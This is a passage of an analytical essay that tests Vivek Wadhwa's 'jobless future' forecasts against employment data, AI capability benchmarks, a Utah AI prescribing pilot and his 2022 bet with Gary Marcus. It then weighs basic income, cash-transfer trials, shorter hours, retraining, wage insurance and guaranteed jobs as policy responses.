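Wadhwa's forecast that American and European jobs would rise before they fell has held up so far. American payrolls grew from about 139 million in July 2014 to about 158 million at the end of 2025, and unemployment fell from 6.2 to 4.4 percent. In the European Union, the share of people aged 20 to 64 with a job rose from under 70 percent in 2014 to almost 76 percent in 2024. Most of the new work was outside the fields he expected to grow, building factories and programming robots. American health care and social assistance alone added about five million jobs.

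It is unclear whether the fall in jobs has begun. In *AI could cause a Jobs Armageddon*, California state senator McNerney (2026) notes that the country added only 181,000 jobs in 2025, compared with 1.46 million in 2024, and lost 92,000 in February 2026. McNerney is worried about AI but also reports that many economists partly blame tariffs, immigration policy and high interest rates.

Companies' own explanations do not settle this. Burleigh (2026) reported in Fortune that companies announced 1.2 million American job cuts in 2025. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas found that employers attributed about 54,800 of that year's cuts to AI, up from 12,700 in 2024, according to Caribbean National Weekly's *Growing alarm over AI costing jobs*. The share attributed to AI was therefore under 5 percent, but growing fast. The true figure could be lower, because blaming AI looks better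 than admitting to falling sales, or higher, because companies don't announce the jobs they cut by leaving vacancies unfilled. MIT FutureTech's *Here's a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs* (2025) also said it was too soon to tell how much AI was to blame.

### Office workers

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, well within the ten years Wadhwa had allowed for AI to start on most office work. He forecast AI's capabilities well, at a time when few people expected machines to write a passable report so soon. It is less clear whether AI has put office workers out of work, and the two most careful early studies seem to disagree.

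In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and tracked employment by age, using monthly records on millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. From late 2022 to July 2025, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 6 percent, while the number of older workers in those occupations grew by 6 to 9 percent. They also compared young workers within the same firm, so that a company's bad year would not distort the result, and found a 13 percent decline in the most exposed jobs relative to the least exposed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do the work rather than to help with it.

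*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that chatbots had close to zero effect on earnings and recorded hours in Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, teachers and programmers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers who took up chatbots with those who did not, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that did not, before and after ChatGPT's release. Users saved about 3 percent of their time on average. The researchers could rule out average effects on earnings and hours larger than 1 percent.

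The Danish and American results can both be true, because the Danish study mainly covers people who already had jobs, and the American study also finds no decline among experienced staff. Data on workers' pay don't capture people whom firms never hired. The Danish records also end in 2024, when AI tools were weaker. The American finding is less secure, because technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic and interest rates rose in 2022. Comparing workers within the same firm partly corrects for this, but a firm that is cutting costs may stop hiring junior programmers before it stops hiring junior cleaners.

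In *AI Isn't Coming for Your Job Yet*, the industry analyst Patience (July 2026) reviewed American, British and European data and similarly found no economy-wide shock and only one real effect, on entry-level jobs in the most exposed occupations.

If that is right, Wadhwa misjudged which age group would be hurt. He expected older workers to lose their jobs while the young trained for new ones. So far, older office workers have mostly kept their jobs, and young people are having trouble getting hired. Retraining does not help much with that, since many of them, such as computer science graduates, have already trained for the new work.

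His forecasts about office work in individual countries have not come true either. In 2016 he wrote that automation would decimate India's IT and call-centre industries, but he did not say when. India's technology industry employed about 3.7 million people at the time. According to an interview published by Investment Reports, it later employed nearly 5.92 million.

All of these figures describe the effects of AI weaker than today's. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, in fields such as design, animation and data analysis, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3 percent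 for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for two other leading models.

Unlike most jobs, a freelance project comes with a brief and a clear end, and an agent that fails more than half the time still needs someone to check its work. But a rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in 13 months is very fast. It seems at odds with MIT research from earlier in the year, which Startup Fortune's *MIT Research* (2026) summarised as showing gradual change through 2029, with time for workers to adapt. Employment data from 2025 cannot show how firms will use agents that became this capable only in late 2026.

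### Doctors

In 2016 Wadhwa told Moorthy that within about five years AI analysis of cancer data would be mandatory, because a doctor who made a mistake without it would be sued. The United States has no such rule, and it has more doctors than it had in 2014. IBM, whose Watson system was his main example, sold most of its health-data business in 2022.

The part about prescribing has begun to happen on a very small scale. On 5 October 2026, Utah started a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah was already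 letting another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications.

Wadhwa thought the law would force doctors to use AI. In practice, the law has mostly limited how quickly AI may replace them. But the Utah acne pilot removes the doctor from each routine case after its first stages, so it is an example of what he described twelve years earlier, in 2014.

### What Wadhwa said after 2017

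Wadhwa's own list of "jobless future" columns ends in June 2017. When he wrote about the speed of AI progress again in 2022, he was sceptical.

That May Elon Musk had said he expected artificial general intelligence by 2029. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that he was wrong, and set out the terms in Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. Musk would win if, in 2029, AI could do at least three of these five things:

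- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' motives
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Marcus would win if AI passed two or fewer of the tests. In 2024 he added that a single system had to pass all three tests. Wadhwa was the first to match the stake, and others brought the pool to $500,000. Musk had not replied a week later, so the bet remained an offer. By late 2026 AI systems were writing long computer-checked proofs, so at least the last test is within reach.

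In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) wrote that there was "a giant gap" between existing AI and the kind Musk had in mind, and that existing AI still failed at everyday tasks such as driving as well as a person does. They complained that the self-driving taxis Musk had promised still hadn't arrived, and they wanted people who hype AI's near-term prospects to stand by their claims. Wadhwa did not mention that he had himself promised self-driving cars by 2020.

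The bet is very hard to reconcile with his earlier forecasts. In 2014 he had said humans would have a role until 2029 at best. Eight years later he was willing to bet $100,000 that in 2029 AI would still fail most of a list of tasks that includes cooking dinner and writing reliable software. The bet conflicts with the forecast he gave Moorthy, that robots would do basically all human jobs by about 2030 and AI would write AI. Machines arguably don't need general intelligence to displace most workers, since a self-driving truck need not understand novels, so a forecast limited to drivers and welders might still be consistent with the bet.

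His two Fortune columns on AI from autumn 2024 are also hard to reconcile. In September, Wadhwa (2024) called the recent progress in generative AI "just the warm-up" in *The future is charging at us*, and expected robotic housekeepers that cook and clean to become as common as dishwashers in the coming years. He expected AI doctors to assist human doctors, not replace them, a clear retreat from 2014, when he thought the country would need fewer human doctors. He mentions employment once, in a list of concerns that includes privacy and security.

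Five weeks later, Wadhwa (2024) argued in *The next wave of AI won't be driven by LLMs* that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, might already have peaked. He wrote that they could not think critically or solve complex problems as people can, and that making them larger would not fix this. He still expected a revolution, but from other methods, such as systems that combine neural networks with explicit logical rules. The models that now complete two-fifths of the freelance projects were developed from the ones he thought might have peaked. His warning about office work, which these models have begun to bear out, has held up better than his later doubts about the technology.

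Fortune's list of his columns ends in May 2025, and the four from that year are about Donald Trump, Ukraine, visas and Indian health care. Neither list has anything from 2025 or 2026 on AI and jobs.

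## Basic income, shorter hours and retraining as responses

Wadhwa was much surer that jobs would disappear than about what to do afterwards. His view changed most on universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone with no work requirement or means test. In his second column of July 2015, *We need a new version of capitalism for the jobless future*, he presented UBI favourably and objected to Martin Ford's idea of tying the payment to education or service. He was already worried about the dignity of people without jobs.

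By June 2017 that worry had become his main objection to a basic income. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates were calling for one, and Wadhwa accused them of shifting responsibility to Washington. He wrote that the payments would not replace the purpose, social standing and identity that people get from their jobs. He also thought politicians who were cutting health care and food stamps would never spend trillions of dollars on a new benefit.

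In September 2017 Wadhwa still said of basic income that "something like that is needed," though he called Silicon Valley's version socialism, in an interview for Carnegie Council's *The Driver in the Driverless Car with Vivek Wadhwa* (2017). A few months later, in *Handouts won't fix this jobless future*, Wadhwa (2017) still counted it as part of a comprehensive solution. But he had changed his mind about how much it would solve. In December 2016, in Gulf News' *What Hawking got right and wrong about this age*, he had thought that if technology met everyone's needs, people could deal with the psychological side of joblessness afterwards. Six months later he put the psychological side first. He also moved closer to Ford's position, telling the Carnegie Council that people should have some way to "earn money."

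His political objection to basic income is inconsistent with his June 2017 column. There he recommended proposals by policy researchers Edward Alden and Robert Litan, but complained that they had limited themselves to what both parties might accept, and wrote that "we need to go beyond politics." If Congress is a reason to reject basic income, he should consider it when judging other proposals too. Congress was also less predictable than he thought. In 2020 and 2021 it sent most American adults three payments worth up to $3,200 in total, although these were emergency measures.

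Marc Andreessen, who never believed in the jobless future, raised the same objection about purpose. An op-ed published by ArcaMax quotes him as writing in 2023 that a basic income would "turn people into zoo animals to be farmed by the state." The objection suits Andreessen better than Wadhwa, because Andreessen expects there to be jobs and can compare life on a basic income with life in work. If Wadhwa's forecast is right, most people will lose the purpose their jobs gave them whether or not they receive a basic income, and without one they will also have no income.

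### The cost, and taxing robots to meet it

The United States has about 267 million adults. Paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost

267 million × $12,000 ≈ $3.2 trillion a year

before any savings or new taxes. The federal government spent about $7 trillion on everything in the 2025 financial year. And $12,000 is still less than the official poverty guideline for a person living alone, which was $15,650 in 2025.

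Wadhwa was right that a basic income would cost trillions of dollars. Its defenders reply that the gross figure exaggerates the burden, because many people would pay the money back in tax. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), by the economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner, points out that with suitably progressive taxes only people on low incomes come out ahead. Even a flat tax would have this effect. Americans receive very roughly $20 trillion a year in income other than government benefits, so an extra 16 percent tax on that income would cover a basic income of $12,000 a year. Someone earning $30,000 would pay $4,800 and gain $7,200 overall. Someone earning $75,000 would break even, and someone earning $150,000 would lose $12,000.

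That calculation works only while people have earnings to tax, and wages are more than half of the $20 trillion. If the income went to the owners of machines instead, as in Lawrence Summers's model, the government would have to collect most of the money from those owners. Gates suggested taxing robots to support the people they displace. Wadhwa's late-2017 article is subtitled "Taxing robots to pay for millions unemployed won't work," but he argues only against the payments and gives no reason why the tax would fail.

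A tax on industrial robots would pay for very little of a basic income. American companies have roughly 400,000 of these robots. If each has eliminated 3.3 jobs, which is Acemoglu and Restrepo's national estimate, and its owner pays $10,000 a year in tax for each lost job, the tax would raise about $13 billion a year. That is enough to give every displaced worker $10,000 a year, which is close to what Gates had in mind, but it is only 0.4 percent of the cost of the basic income. To raise trillions, the tax would have to cover software and company profits generally, and tax officials would struggle to separate software that replaces workers from software that helps them.

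The case for a modest tax of this kind is stronger. In 2020 Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25 percent or more, but equipment and software at only about 5 percent. A company could therefore save money by replacing a worker with a machine that was no more productive. Narrowing that gap would remove a reason for pointless automation, whatever the government did with the revenue.

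### What the cash trials found

Trials in Finland, the United States and Germany have tested basic income by giving payments to people chosen at random. Finland's social insurance agency, Kela, ran its national trial in 2017 and 2018 with unemployed people, who kept the payment if they found work. The American trial grew out of the belief of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI might make some form of basic income necessary, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) measured how the American payments affected work. For the German trial, *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) also measured effects on work, and *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) looked at wellbeing.

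| | Finland | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 2,000 unemployed people | 1,000 people on low incomes | 107 people living alone on below-average incomes |
| Payment | €560 a month for 2 years | $1,000 a month for 3 years | €1,200 a month for 3 years |
| Comparison group | Unemployed people on ordinary benefits | 2,000 people who got $50 a month | 1,580 people with no monthly payment |
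| Work | About 6 more days of work in the second year | 1 to 2 fewer hours a week; 4.1 points fewer in the labour market | No change in the share employed |
| Wellbeing | Higher life satisfaction, less mental strain | Better in the first year only | Better throughout, and 18 months afterwards |

None of these trials led people to stop working on the scale that critics of basic income fear. The American recipients did work less, and spent most of the extra time on leisure. Their incomes, excluding the payments, fell by about $1,800 a year relative to the comparison group. That loss of income matters to a government that needs the tax, but people working an hour or two less would hardly matter in the economy Wadhwa expected, where machines do most of the work.

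The wellbeing results are more relevant to his argument, but they conflict. In Germany, recipients' sense of purpose rose by 0.25 standard deviations and their life satisfaction by 0.43. They also saved more, slept longer and saw more of their friends. In the United States, the early gains disappeared after a year. Bohmann and colleagues suggest the gains faded because the American payments went to households with three members on average, so each recipient had less money to spend freely. Germany's public health insurance may also have helped. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers tested neither. The Finnish gains are less certain because only 31 percent of recipients and 20 percent of the comparison group answered the survey.

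The German trial suggests that money can add to people's sense of purpose, which Wadhwa did not allow for, but not that it can replace a job, because the recipients kept theirs. Bohmann and colleagues think keeping their jobs probably contributed to the gains, since work gives people a routine, company and status. They had excluded anyone on long-term unemployment benefits, the people most like those Wadhwa was worried about. Finland's recipients were unemployed, but they could look for work in an economy that was creating jobs. Their payment was also about the same as the basic unemployment benefit, so the trial mainly tested the effect of removing the benefit's conditions.

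No trial of this kind can show what happens when jobs run out. A few thousand recipients are too few to change wages or rents in their area, and none of them paid higher taxes to fund the scheme. They also knew when the money would stop, so they had good reason to keep their jobs. *Universal basic income in a financial equilibrium* (2026) uses a mathematical model to avoid the problem of scale. Each person's basic income depends on how much everyone else works, as it would in a national scheme. But people can still earn a given wage by working, so the model doesn't include a shortage of jobs either.

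### Sharing out the work

In 2014 Wadhwa had proposed a 10 to 20 hour week, and he expected prices to fall so far that some people would not need to work at all. The effect of shorter hours on someone who earns $30 an hour is easy to work out:

| Hours a week | Weekly pay at $30 an hour | Hourly pay needed to keep $1,200 | Or the fall in prices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $1,200 | $30 | None |
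| 32 | $960 | $37.50 | 20 percent |
| 20 | $600 | $60 | 50 percent |
| 10 | $300 | $120 | 75 percent |

Hourly pay can double if workers produce twice as much per hour and employers pass on the whole gain. At the usual productivity growth of 2 percent a year, that takes about 35 years, and people could halve their hours on the same income only by taking the entire gain as free time. Hourly pay would not double in the economy Summers described, where machines replace workers and wages fall.

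Wadhwa relied on falling prices instead. He told the Carnegie Council that food, energy and transport would cost almost nothing, so people would not need much money. But these make up only about a third of American household spending, so a family on half pay would still be worse off even if they were free. Housing is the biggest expense, and in many cities its price depends on land, which robots cannot make more of. In September 2015, Wadhwa and Fertik predicted in *What we'll encounter on the path to the jobless future* that shelter and health care would become almost free too, but they did not explain how.

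Wadhwa also discussed the three-day week proposed by the Mexican billionaire Carlos Slim. It is a much smaller change than it sounds, because Slim suggested days of about 11 hours, or 33 hours a week, and retirement at 70 or 75. Someone who worked 33 hours a week from age 20 to 75 would work slightly more hours over a lifetime than someone who worked 40 hours a week from 20 to 65.

Shorter hours also have a poor record of creating jobs. West German unions won shorter hours from 1985 onwards in the hope of raising employment. The economist Jennifer Hunt found in 1999 that hourly wages rose to make up most of the lost pay, and that employment did not increase and may have fallen. Matthieu Chemin and Etienne Wasmer found that France's 35-hour week had no significant effect on employment when they compared Alsace-Moselle, where local holiday rules let employers cut hours by less, with the rest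 of the country. If employers have to pay the same for fewer hours, each hour costs more, so they have less reason to hire. Expecting them to divide the same work among more people is the lump-of-labour fallacy. Unemployed people may also lack the skills to take over the hours that others give up, as when a driver who cannot program is looking for work and a programmer's hours are halved.

The Week's *Don't expect a robot utopia to spare you from working* replied to Wadhwa's 2014 column and denied that technology would shorten the working week. But a report that Senator Bernie Sanders released in October 2025 called for a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, along with a robot tax. As the table shows, hourly pay would have to rise by a quarter, which is demanding but far more realistic than a 10-hour week.

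### Retraining and wage insurance

In 2014 Wadhwa wrote that most of the workforce could not retrain in time, but he kept recommending retraining. In 2015 he and Fertik proposed learning accounts of several thousand dollars for approved courses. In November 2016 he and Alden called for better retraining in the Quartz article *When the US government underestimated globalization, workers suffered*. They noted that among the mostly rich countries of the OECD, only Mexico and Chile spent less on retraining, relative to their wealth, than the United States. A month later he dismissed Stephen Hawking's plan to share resources and retrain the unemployed as "wishful thinking." He may have meant only that politicians would not do it, since he blamed them in the next paragraph.

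In 2017, Wadhwa called the proposals in Alden and Litan's *A New Deal for the Twenty-First Century* (2017) "a good start". Alden and Litan wanted the government to help people pay for training but not to provide the training itself. Anyone could borrow for courses throughout their life and repay a share of their later income, up to a limit. For example, someone who borrowed $10,000 might never have to repay more than $20,000. They also supported wage subsidies and wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job.

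A limited form of wage insurance has existed since 2002 for workers over 50 who lose their jobs to foreign trade. It pays half of the lost income for two years, up to $10,000 in total. A driver whose income falls from $50,000 to $40,000 would therefore receive $5,000 a year for two years. In 2016, Barack Obama proposed extending the scheme to all displaced workers. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost at $27 billion over ten years, an average of $2.7 billion a year, which is less than a thousandth of the annual cost of the basic income.

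The evidence for wage insurance is good. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive (2024) compared workers just old enough for the existing scheme with workers slightly too young for it. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more in the long run, and the scheme paid for itself. However, it pays nothing to people who never find another job. In Brookings' *Wage insurance* (2016), Litan argued that the best training happens on the job "in the absence of a major career change," but a truck driver whose whole occupation disappears needs to change careers.

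Retraining has a mixed record. Hyman (2018) found that American workers who received training and other help after losing jobs to trade earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years than similar workers who did not, though their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of that period. Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomised trials of programmes that train low-paid workers for particular industries, and found earnings gains of 12 to 34 percent. So Wadhwa was too pessimistic if he thought retraining rarely works. But these programmes screen their applicants, and nobody has shown that they would work as well for everyone who loses a job. Scale is also a problem. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for people displaced by trade, covered 58,000 people in 2015, when nearly 8 million Americans were unemployed.

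Wadhwa adopted Alden and Litan's remedies, including wage insurance and career loans, but not their reasoning. Alden and Litan reject basic income chiefly because they think it rests on the lump-of-labour fallacy, and they doubt that work will run short. If they are right, it makes sense to help people into new jobs. Laura Tyson and Lenny Mendonca argued similarly, in Project Syndicate's *The Pie-in-the-Sky UBI*, that basic income distracts policymakers from the problems workers already have. But Wadhwa forecast, in the same column in which he adopted the remedies, that most jobs would disappear by 2032. If that happens, wage insurance and career loans can help only a minority. They are useful mainly if he is wrong about the number of jobs but right that people will have trouble moving between them.

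Wadhwa also considered using AI to match people with vacancies. This could shorten the search for a job, but a driver would still have to learn the new work, and there would still have to be a vacancy.

### Guaranteed jobs

Wadhwa also considered public works, which would address his objection about purpose more directly than cash does. The best recent evidence comes from Gramatneusiedl in Austria, which includes the old factory settlement of Marienthal. When Marienthal's textile mill closed around 1930, the sociologist Marie Jahoda and colleagues found that the unemployed villagers had plenty of free time but borrowed fewer library books and lost their sense of time. The villagers were also very poor, so the study could not separate the effects of losing work from those of losing income.

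A pilot scheme that began in 2020 offered a job to every long-term unemployed resident, and almost all accepted. Kasy and Lehner, who evaluated it, report large improvements in people's daily structure, social contact and sense of shared purpose. Long-term unemployment almost disappeared, and they found no sign that the scheme displaced other jobs. They agree with Wadhwa that cash alone does not provide meaning or status. In 2026 they proposed combining a basic income for everyone with guaranteed jobs for the long-term unemployed.

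They also argue that a basic income gives employed workers more bargaining power, because people who can afford to quit can demand better pay. Workers have this power as long as employers need them. In Restrepo's model, the cost of computing limits wages even if workers can easily afford to quit.

The Austrian scheme cost the public a net of only €220 per participant per month, partly because participants stopped drawing unemployment benefits. The saving would be smaller in the United States, where most unemployed people lose their benefits after about six months. A national scheme in a jobless economy would also have to find useful work for tens of millions of people, even though machines could do most of it for less.
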